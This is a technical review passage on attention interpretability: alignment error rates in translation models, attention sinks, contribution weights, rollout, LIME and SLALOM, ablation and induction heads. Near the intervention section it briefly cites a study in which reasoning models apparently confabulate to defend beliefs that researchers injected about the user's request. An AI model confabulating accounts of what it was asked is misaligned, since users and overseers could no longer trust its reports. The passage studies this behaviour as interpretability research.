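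1. It averages the weights of the eight heads in the last decoder layer and treats the result as a distribution over source positions.
2. It keeps the six positions with the largest averages.
3. For each of the six, it combines the encoder state with the decoder state and the previous output word, then predicts a distribution over the vocabulary.
4. It weights the six predictions by the averages from step 1 and adds them up.

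Shankar and colleagues' beam-joint method uses the same approximation in recurrent models.

Bahar and colleagues measured the AER on 504 German-English sentence pairs with human word alignments. They ignored attention to the final full stop and the end-of-sentence marker because the ordinary transformer attended heavily to both.

| Model | AER, last layer (%) | AER, all layers averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
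| Ordinary transformer | 71.4 | 57.1 |
| Latent attention transformer | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Ordinary recurrent model (one attention layer) | 51.5 | – |
| Latent attention recurrent model (one attention layer) | 49.0 | – |

The latent alignment helped most in the last layer, where the model uses the weights as probabilities. Even there, the transformer aligned words less accurately than an ordinary recurrent model. BLEU rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 points on average in each of four translation directions, and the model was about 2.7 times slower than an ordinary transformer.

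The weighted sum also makes the weights look like stronger evidence about the prediction than they are. The decoder state already contains information from the whole source sentence, gathered through six layers of soft attention, so a prediction "from position $j$" can use words at other positions. The model also needs several positions. When Bahar and colleagues let it use only the top one while translating, BLEU fell from 32.2 to 30.7.

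Bahar and colleagues think the AER stays high mainly because the model computes a prior alignment, without using the current word or the rest of the translation. But this can't be the whole reason, since the AER also depends on the layer, the data and the model. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, which also computed alignments without using the target word, the fifth of six layers gave an AER of 32.6% in a small transformer trained on parliamentary debates. The same method gave 66.8% in a larger transformer trained on more varied text. The larger model's alignments were best after only five passes through the training data, with an AER of 42.7%, so they got worse while the model was still learning to translate.

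### Aligning a word the model has already seen

Three groups let the alignment depend on the word to be aligned. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, added an attention layer on top of a trained transformer and left the transformer's parameters unchanged. The new layer predicts the next word from a weighted average of source vectors alone, with no residual connection to carry other information. For a known translation, they then adjusted the layer's attention weights with three steps of gradient descent to make each actual word more probable.

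From German to English, averaging all of the transformer's own attention weights gave an alignment error rate (AER) of 66.5%. The new layer reduced it to 31.5%, adjusting the weights to 26.6%, and merging both directions to 21.2%. But when Zenkel and colleagues started the adjustment from random weights instead of the layer's own, the AER was 65.9%, and different random starts led to different alignments. Searching for weights that favour the right word therefore doesn't reliably find the source word it translates. Jain and Wallace similarly found several sets of weights for one prediction.

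Garg and colleagues trained one head in the fifth decoder layer to reproduce alignments taken from an ordinary transformer's attention, so they needed no human labels. Their decoder runs twice, once on the preceding words to learn translation and once on the full target sentence to learn alignment. Giving the decoder the full sentence reduced the alignment error rate (AER) from 25.4% to 20.2%. Training instead on alignments from GIZA++, a program that fits several of IBM's word alignment models, reduced it to 16.0%. BLEU hardly changed in either case.

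Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, extract word alignments from attention weights without additional training. Suppose a decoder has just written "the". It reads "the" as input, computes its attention weights and predicts "house". Researchers had treated these weights as the alignment of "house", but Chen and colleagues treat them as the alignment of "the". They align each word one step after the decoder predicts it, when the decoder reads it as input.

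When Chen and colleagues used the weights from the later step and switched from the fifth layer to the third, the German-to-English AER fell from 33.3% to 20.9%. The fifth layer gave 80.5% at the later step. Lower layers apparently align the word the decoder has just read, while the fifth aligns the word it is about to write. Garg and colleagues had found AERs of 90% or more in the first three layers and concluded that these layers didn't seem to learn meaningful alignments, but they had compared the weights with the wrong word. A similar shift might explain Koehn and Knowles's displaced German-to-English links, although Chen and colleagues studied only transformers.

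They chose the layers without human alignments, by picking the pair that agreed best between the two translation directions. They also trained a small additional module on the resulting alignments. The table gives the AERs they report for all these methods after merging both directions.

| Method | German-English | French-English | Romanian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention before the word is known | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
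| Gradients | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Zenkel and colleagues | 21.2 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
| Garg and colleagues, full target sentence | 20.2 | 7.7 | 26.0 |
| Garg and colleagues, trained on GIZA++ | 16.0 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, attention one step later | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, additional module | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.2 |
| fast-align | 25.7 | 12.1 | 31.8 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |

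The French figures are low partly because 13,400 of the 17,438 human links for French are marked only as possible. Zenkel and colleagues point out that this favours GIZA++, which proposes the fewest links.

The gradient method comes from *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019), which argues that translation models do learn interpretable alignments, but that only suitable methods reveal them. This method also uses the actual target word, because it takes the gradient of that word's probability. Yet it aligned words about as badly as ordinary attention. One possible reason is that gradients are noisy. Another is that the words that influence a prediction differ from the words a person would link to it.

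Chen and colleagues write that attention weights are sufficient for an accurate "word alignment interpretation" if one picks the right step and layer. Their method does show which words correspond, but it is a poor way to explain why the model wrote a word. It uses weights that the decoder computes after choosing the word, so they can't have contributed to that choice.

People who only need word alignments can get them without attention weights. *OmniAlign* (2026) compares the vectors that a multilingual model computes for the words of two sentences, turns the similarities into probabilities in each direction and keeps only the links found in both directions. This method can align human translations, where there is no translation model to explain.

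### Bad alignments that reflect the prediction

A translated word can depend more on the translation so far than on any source word. After "ladies and", an English speaker expects "gentlemen" without looking at the German. Human annotators will still link "gentlemen" to its German counterpart. A model that relies on "ladies and" therefore gets a worse alignment error rate (AER) if its attention accurately reflects how little it used the source.

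Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, argue that this happens regularly. In their German-to-English transformers, the AER was 47.7% for the word about to be written and 29.8% for the word just read. Wrong links from words to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker made up 60.6% of the errors for the word about to be written.

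They attribute this to the value vectors. In four of five models trained from different random starts, the end marker's value vectors had almost zero length, and in the fifth the full stop's did. If such a token gets a weight of 0.9 and an ordinary word gets 0.1, attention adds only about a tenth of what it would if the word had all the weight. The residual connection still passes on what the decoder has computed from the translation so far. A large weight on such a token therefore means that this layer adds little information from the source, not that the token is important.

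To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight random noise to the vectors of the source words and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. They then did the same for the preceding words of the translation. In their main example, the prediction of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the preceding English words, and the decoder put much of its attention on the end tokens when predicting it. For the first piece of the name "Burtone", the decoder relied almost entirely on the source.

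Across the test set, more than half of the attention went to the end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 6.8% of numbers. This fits the explanation, since context often determines a preposition but rarely a number. Other word classes fit less well. The share was 24% for nouns but only 4.5% for auxiliary verbs, even though auxiliary verbs are often easy to predict from context.

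Ignoring the weights on end tokens reduced the two AERs to 39.3% and 23.5%. So even when the end tokens had the largest weight, the next largest often fell on the right source word.

These results show that alignment errors aren't necessarily errors of explanation, but the paper's claim that attention weights "largely explain model predictions" goes further than its evidence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared source and target contributions in detail on one sentence and didn't test whether changing attention weights changed the predictions. Their interpretation also requires the value vectors, because someone who saw only the heat map would conclude that "gentlemen" came from a full stop.

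This difficulty is greater in a language model that translates from a prompt, because attention is divided among the instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which uses attention to decide when a live translation can safely continue, scores every head against word alignments from another model and keeps the best eight for each language pair. In 78 test cases, 81% of the attention from the drafted words went to parts of the prompt outside the source sentence, and only 17% went to the source. The system discards the attention outside the source, which is reasonable for finding corresponding words but would leave a lot out of an explanation.

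### Attention maps as hints for a student model

A different test is whether an explanation helps another model reach the same output. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues used eight methods to produce maps that score every source word for every target word in a trained "teacher" model (*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, 2026). They then trained a "student" model from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, combining each map with the student's attention scores before the softmax.

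Their maps depend on the finished translation, and the student receives them even during testing. A map can therefore reveal something about the answer, such as the order in which the translation covers the source words, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the BLEU scores to rank the methods and don't treat them as ordinary translation results.

The table gives BLEU for German-to-English translation when the student multiplies its encoder's self-attention scores by the map. The "human" columns use human translations as the target, while the middle column uses the teacher's translations. The two teachers are Marian and mBART.

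| Map | Marian, human | Marian, teacher's own | mBART, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Gradient at the input | 33.8 | 66.6 | 28.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 24.9 |

Value zeroing, a form of erasure test, sets one word's value vector to zero and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs and random starting points. Attention and value zeroing also did best when Marian was translating from French and Arabic. Random maps lowered BLEU to 23.0 when translating from German, so the improvement depends on what the map contains.

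The middle column is the most relevant to faithfulness because the student's task there is to reproduce the teacher's own translation. But a map can help the student do this without showing what caused the teacher's output. For example, a perfect word alignment would help the student by revealing the order of the translation, even if the teacher's output had depended on other words.

Putting the maps into the student's attention probably favours attention maps. Marian and its student have the same architecture, so the student receives the teacher's attention in the part of the network best suited to using it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide evidence of this advantage. They trained another transformer to reconstruct the maps and found that the better it identified a method's three highest-scoring source words, the more that method helped the student. The correlation with BLEU was between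 0.88 and 0.97, and they conclude that "the student benefits from what it can imitate". The reconstructing transformer produces its maps with an attention layer, so it isn't surprising that attention maps were the easiest for it to reproduce.

Some results suggest that this advantage alone does not explain the ranking. Value zeroing did about as well as attention with Marian and much better with mBART, even though it scores words by the effect of removing them. With mBART, attention put a large weight on the last source token for every target word, as in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's models. Three of the four ways of combining this attention map with the student's scores left BLEU slightly below the baseline when translating from German.

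Attention maps also failed to improve translation when used in the student's cross-attention, where the decoder attends to the source and where one would expect them to fit best. For translation from German, the BLEU score was 25.6 with multiplication and between 15.7 and 20.0 with the other three operations, all below the baseline. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that once the student produces a word that differs from the target translation, the rest of the map no longer matches its output. They suggest that the encoder benefits more because it has the whole map from the start. If so, the large gains come partly from advance information about the translation.

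The comparison may also favor attention, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads but took most gradient maps from the first layer. The gradient method they applied to the last encoder layer did better than the others. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to delete the source words ranked highest in each map and measure how much the teacher's own translation changes, without using a student.

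## Reading weights across the layers and heads of a transformer

Most of the models in the 2019 experiments had one attention step just before the output layer, whereas BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each and computes 144 attention distributions for every position. Making a single heat map of the input requires choosing among these distributions or combining them, and even the weights of a single head can be misleading.

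### A large weight on a small vector

After a head averages the value vectors, it uses an output matrix to convert the result back to the size of the model's states. Both steps are linear, so we can apply the output matrix to each value vector first. If $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector for position $j$, the head's output for position $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

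Position $j$ therefore contributes $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, and a large weight on a tiny vector adds little. Suppose a head attends to two positions:

| Position | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight × vector | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.8 | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.16, 0.08) | 0.18 |
| "bore" | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.40 |

A heat map would shade the full stop four times as heavily as "bore", although "bore" contributes a vector more than twice as long.

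Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying the attention weight by the transformed vector and using the length of the result instead of the weight alone. They measured both in BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

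For ordinary words, the weight and the vector's length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For the separator token that BERT places after each paragraph, the correlation was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. This explains why, as Clark and colleagues found in 2019, separators get very large weights in BERT but changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add.

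Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT apparently reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a heat map of the weights doesn't show.

Using vector lengths also improved word alignments in a German-to-English transformer, reducing the alignment error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this mainly to tokens with short vectors, such as the end-of-sentence marker. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also observed these short vectors.

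### Why so much weight falls on the first token

An attention sink is a token that attracts heavy attention regardless of its meaning. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often has the largest attention weight in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

Xiao and colleagues named this phenomenon the attention sink while trying to make models process long texts efficiently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that keeping only the most recent tokens in memory worked until the first few tokens of the text were dropped, and then perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens as well fixed the problem. The model therefore relies on these tokens, but not for their meaning. An experiment in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted the same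 meaningless token at a chosen position in every training text. The token became the sink when it was placed second, but when it was placed about sixteenth or later, the first token was the sink again.

The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. A head with nothing to add can put its weight on a token with a tiny value vector. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two examples from earlier research. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B is active on code, but on Wikipedia articles it attends almost entirely to the first token.

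Ran-Milo proved that a sink is unavoidable in an artificial version of this behaviour. The model must output the average of the preceding words when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a head put much weight on ordinary words at the other positions, their value vectors would have to be nearly zero for the output to be zero, and the head then couldn't compute their average at the trigger. A one-layer softmax model that does the task well must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A model whose weights don't have to sum to 1 can do the task perfectly with no sink.

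According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the first token is a convenient sink in a language model because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components and reports that disrupting any one of them weakens, removes or moves the sink. But each component is missing from some other models that still have sinks, so the mechanism varies between models.

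Some sinks do pass on information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. Null sinks have tiny value vectors, while broadcast sinks add roughly the same substantial vector to many positions. They found both kinds in image transformers. Setting a null sink's value vector to zero barely changed the model's final representations of the image, but zeroing a broadcast sink's vector changed them considerably. Replacing a broadcast sink's vector with one from another image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so much of what the sink adds doesn't depend on the image.

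Redesigning the heads doesn't necessarily remove attention sinks. When Fesser and colleagues trained a model with gates that let each head scale down its output, null sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

### Adding direction: contribution weights

Vector length leaves out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, even though both have large products of weight and length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the combined output $o_i$:

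$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot \alpha_{ij}f(x_j)}{\|o_i\|^2}=\alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\;\cos\bigl(o_i,f(x_j)\bigr)$$

These contribution weights sum to 1 but can be negative. In the example above, the output is (0.24, 0.08), which gives "bore" a contribution of 1.5 and the full stop −0.5. The full stop has 80% of the attention weight, but it cancels part of the contribution from "bore". For a layer with several heads, $o_i$ is the sum of all their outputs, and the contributions sum to 1 across all heads and positions.

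In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token had 70.8% of the attention weight on average but only 14.2% of the contribution. In a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%. The paper lists identical results for a 3-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion one, so one row may be a copying error.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also calculated how much of the variation in contribution each factor accounts for in LLaMA-3.1-8B. These are the values of $R^2$, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

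| Predictor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |

Attention weights alone account for less than half of the variation in contribution, even among later tokens. But contribution is by definition the product of all three factors, so the table shows only what the weights leave out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used removal tests to address the separate question of whether contribution weights are more faithful.

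They ran these tests on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token in each head by its average contribution to later positions, ignoring the sign. Then they set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity on school mathematics problems and educational web pages. If the score is a good measure, perplexity should rise sharply when the highest-scoring tokens' vectors are zeroed and only slightly when the lowest-scoring tokens' vectors are.

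Raw attention weights did worst overall. Multiplying them by vector length helped, and adding direction helped most. The main exception was DeepSeek-7B on web pages, where the measures ranked differently at first when the top tokens were removed. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on tests such as multiple-choice questions at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to drop.

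The test favours any measure that includes vector length, because zeroing a tiny vector can hardly change anything. That advantage can't explain the whole result, since contribution weights also did better than the measures that use length but not direction.

A more serious limitation is that the main tests never removed sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Ranking tokens by contribution weight avoided this because sinks ranked lower, but a low rank didn't make a sink safe to remove. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and removing its lowest-ranked tokens damaged the model early because some of them were sinks.

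The reason may be that sinks in these models do more than absorb spare weight. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector tends to point away from the others, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Shrinking this vector towards zero steadily increased perplexity. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that the sink cancels small, unwanted contributions from many other tokens. In the two-position example, the output is shortest, at 0.09, when the full stop has a weight of 0.91. With all the weight on the full stop, the output is 0.22 long, because the other position contributes nothing for it to cancel. In image transformers, however, removing the null sinks' value vectors had little effect, so we can't assume that sinks do the same job in every model.

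### Different weights with the same head output

Jain and Wallace found different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved that different weights in a transformer head can give exactly the same output, so everything the model computes afterwards is also the same. This happens when a text is long compared with the head's value vectors, which have 64 numbers each in BERT-base. With 128 tokens, there are at least 63 independent ways to change a position's weights without changing the head's output, and with 512 tokens there are at least 447.

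Brunner and colleagues' "effective attention" leaves out the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, as does the efficient attention that Naim and Asher later proposed. In BERT, effective attention matched the original weights for texts of up to 64 tokens, but the correlation fell as texts got longer. It also lacked the original weights' peak on separators in the middle layers, which fits the finding that separators have short vectors.

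The theorem doesn't establish how different the alternative weights can be, and they may not be able to differ much when one position has nearly all the weight, as in a head with a strong sink. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof doesn't account for how the model computes the weights from queries and keys. The size of the key vectors limits which distributions a head can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to swapping weights in recurrent models on similar grounds.

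### Combining layers: rollout and flow

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how much each input word contributes to the hidden states in BERT. They found that a word usually contributes the most to the state at its own position, but that its share shrinks with each layer. To trace a prediction back to the words, we therefore have to follow the weights through all the layers.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. To represent the residual connection, they then mix the resulting matrix of weights $W$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, which sends each position entirely to itself:

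$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first. Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good" and predicts from the position of "good". As in a language model, "not" can attend only to itself. In the first layer, "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In the second, it gives 0.2 to "not" and 0.8 to itself. With rows and columns in the order "not", "good", the rollout is

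$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.46&0.54\end{pmatrix}$$

A heat map of the second layer would show a weight of only 0.2 for "not", but rollout gives it 0.46 because the first layer had already mixed much of "not" into the state at "good".

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from the prediction back to each word. Up to 0.1 can reach "not" directly from the top layer and up to 0.4 through the first-layer state at "good", for a total of 0.5. Up to 0.6 can reach "good". The results don't sum to 1 because the method calculates each word's flow separately. It also takes much more computation, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as needing too much for large language models.

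Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. They compared the results with two other measures of each word's importance, one from replacing the word with an unknown-word token and one from gradients. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Measure of importance | Raw weights, first layer | Raw weights, last layer | Rollout, all layers | Flow, all layers |
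|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the word | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow matched the effects of replacing words much better than the last layer's raw weights did. But the first layer's raw weights, without any multiplication, did almost as well as rollout. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, correlations with gradients were very low for all three methods: 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

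Rollout makes the strong assumptions that all value vectors are equally long and well aligned and that the residual connection has exactly half the influence in every layer. It also ignores the non-linear layers in between and can't show which output a word supports. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses rollout on an image classifier, notes that rollout doesn't depend on which class has the highest score.

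Sinks make these assumptions especially damaging in language models. Suppose every later token gives the first one a weight of 0.7 in each layer, about the average in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Averaging the weights with the identity matrix then moves 35% of each later token's share to the first token per layer, and none of it can return. After ten layers, rollout would attribute almost 99% of the prediction to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that both methods would favour early tokens in such models and suggested a correction.

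*AtMan* proposes a rival method based on reducing attention to chosen tokens. It also adapts rollout to a generative model and finds that rollout does poorly. In locating the words that answer a question, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the rival method. Recent users of rollout are more careful about what they infer from it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that its "information flow" refers to what the rollout calculation passes along, not to how the model's states change.

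### What a one-layer model leaves out of the weights

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives how attention weights relate to post-hoc explanations in a transformer simple enough to analyze on paper. The model is a classifier with one layer of several attention heads, a linear output and no residual connections. Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained, for example by changing its input or computing gradients.

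With a single head, let $W_\ell v_t$ be the score that word $t$'s value vector would produce if it had all the weight, and $f$ the score the model actually gives. The gradient with respect to the word's input vector is

$$\alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\frac{W_\ell v_t-f}{\sqrt{d}}\;W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the length of a key. The first term is the effect of changing the word's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing its attention weight. The weight multiplies both, as it does in the gradient formula for an averaging encoder, but the gradient also depends on the output layer.

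They then analysed LIME, a popular method that removes random sets of words from a text, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear model to them. For long texts without repeated words, they proved that the LIME score of word $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\bigl(\alpha_t\,W_\ell v_t-\alpha'_t\,W_\ell v'_t\bigr)$$

The second product is the same quantity for the unknown-word token that LIME substitutes for the word, with the token's weight calculated as if the whole text consisted of that token.

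Suppose two words each have an attention weight of 0.02. One would produce a score of 3, the other would produce −3, and the unknown-word token would produce 0. LIME gives the two words scores of 0.09 and −0.09, while a heat map of attention shades them equally.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods give more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their theorems support this for their model, but also suggest a simple fix, which is to multiply each weight by $W_\ell v_t$. This restores the sign and the influence of the output layer, and the product is the part that the gradient and LIME explanations share. The fix is harder in a deep transformer, because later layers transform the result in ways that no single matrix can represent. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis may not carry over directly to such models.

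### Why one score per word may not be enough

Most explanations of this kind give each word one score, and people often read the scores as amounts that add up to the prediction. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that such a sum is the wrong way to describe a transformer, however well the scores are chosen.

They proved that a transformer without information about word positions, whether it has one layer or many, cannot represent an additive model, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. Their proof uses repeated words. An additive model adds a fixed amount for each word, so "perfect perfect" gets twice as much from its words as "perfect". But attention takes an average, and the average of two identical vectors is the same vector. The transformer's output is therefore identical whether the input is "perfect" once,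 twice or ten times.

In practice, transformers receive position information, and many add a special token to the start of every text. With that token, the share of attention on "perfect" can grow with each repetition, so the output can change. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained ordinary models on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. When the input was "perfect" repeated many times, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple networks without attention roughly learned the rule.

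Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word two scores. The value $v$ is the output the word would produce by itself, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts beside other words:

$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j\exp(s(t_j))}$$

The toy review "a lavish bore" already has this form. Its words have importance scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.95 and values of 0, 0.5 and −2, which give a total of −1.3. In an additive explanation, "bore" contributes −1.4, so a second "bore" should lower the total to −2.7. In SLALOM, the second "bore" also reduces the weight of every other word, so the total falls only to about −1.6.

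Researchers can estimate each word's value and importance scores without looking inside the model. A one-word text gives that word's value, and pairing the word with a reference word shows their relative importance. If a model followed the formula exactly, 19 queries would be enough for ten different words.

When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from real reviews, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less squared error than the best competing method. Its advantage was smaller when ranking words by importance. In a test that deletes the most important words first, SLALOM and SHAP, a standard additive method, both averaged 0.032, where lower is better. Additive scores may be good enough for finding the important words, even if they are poor at predicting how much the output will change.

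SLALOM is still a simplification. Its output is a weighted average of the words' values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. If "not" and "bad" each lean negative alone, SLALOM can't make "not bad" positive, although a transformer can. Leemann and colleagues also estimate SLALOM's importance scores from the transformer's inputs and outputs, not from its attention weights, so a close fit describes how the transformer behaves but doesn't show which heads or layers produce that behaviour.

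## Changing attention inside language models to test its effect

A language model can attend more to a word even as the word stops affecting what it writes. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal state so that it wrote about a different topic from the one in the user's request. Attention to the word naming the real topic rose to between 2.0 and 3.4 times its normal level. When the researchers blocked all attention to that word, the model still wrote about the false topic every time. In an unaltered model, the same block made the model lose the real topic every time, while blocking random tokens with the same total attention weight did no harm.

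Only the intervention revealed the difference. Researchers now use several kinds:

| Intervention | What changes |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes zero |
| Mean ablation | The head's output becomes its average over many texts |
| Patching | The head's output becomes the one it produced for another text |
| Blocking | Chosen positions get a weight of exactly zero |
| Biasing | Chosen positions get a higher or lower score before the softmax |

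Zero ablation can give later layers a state that never occurs in normal use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* presents mean ablation as a way to reduce that risk. Patching is more specific. If replacing a head's output for "a lavish bore" with its output for "a lavish treat" makes the prediction more positive, that head carries some of the difference between the two reviews.

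*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies mean ablation to a model that fills in Sudoku grids. One head attends to digits already placed in the middle three columns and lowers the scores for placing them there again. Ablating it weakened this suppression by 1.43 in those columns, compared with −0.17 in a control region. The attention map correctly showed which region the head handles, but not that the head lowers the scores of the digits it attends to.

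### Where a head looks and what it moves

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat these as separate questions. If $x_j$ is the model's state at position $j$, a head adds the following to the state at position $i$:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\bigl(x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j\bigr)$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key parameters and determines which positions the head attends to. $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output parameters and determines what information the head moves from those positions. A heat map of attention weights shows only the result of $W_{QK}$.

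Because of this division, a head can't change what it moves from a word depending on which word attends to it. This causes a kind of mistake that Elhage and colleagues often found in small one-layer models. Suppose that a head with all its weight on "keep" would raise the score of "mind" by 3 and "bay" by 2. If the head's weight on "keep" is 0.8 at both "in" and "at", it adds 2.4 to the score of "mind" and 1.6 to that of "bay" after either word. This helps the model complete "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay", but it also makes "keep it in bay" more likely.

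Elhage and colleagues also use the division as a method, running the model once to record its attention weights and again with the weights frozen at those values. In a model made only of attention layers, the output scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, so researchers can add up each token's contribution exactly. Explaining why the weights took those values is a separate problem. It can be the harder of the two in a model with more than one layer, because earlier heads can change the queries and keys of later ones.

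### An induction head on a repeated sequence

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, depend on such an interaction. Suppose a two-layer model reads the random words "lamp seven green cord lamp". If the sequence is repeating, the next word should be "seven". Elhage and colleagues' account has four steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at "seven" attends to "lamp" and adds to the state at "seven" the information that "lamp" came before it.
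2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "lamp" produces a query that matches positions preceded by "lamp".
3. The key at "seven" matches, so the head puts most of its weight there.
4. The head's value and output parameters raise the score of "seven".

They tested this prediction on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads attended as predicted. When a token had not occurred before, the heads attended to the first token instead, as in other attention sinks.

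Elhage and colleagues also checked the account separately against the model's parameters. If the account is right, $W_{QK}$, combined with the previous-token head, should match identical tokens, and $W_{OV}$ should make a token raise its own score. Both properties tend to give a matrix positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both, although Elhage and colleagues warn that eigenvalues are an imperfect test of copying. They later found a software bug that had hidden some connections. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the four steps are a simplification even for this small model.

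The induction head's heat map correctly shows "seven" as the source of the copied word, but it doesn't show that the head attended to "seven" because of the first "lamp". On this account, replacing the first "lamp" should stop the copying, even if the induction head gave it almost no weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients could also miss the influence of the first "lamp", because when a head already gives "seven" nearly all its weight, a tiny change to the key has almost no effect.

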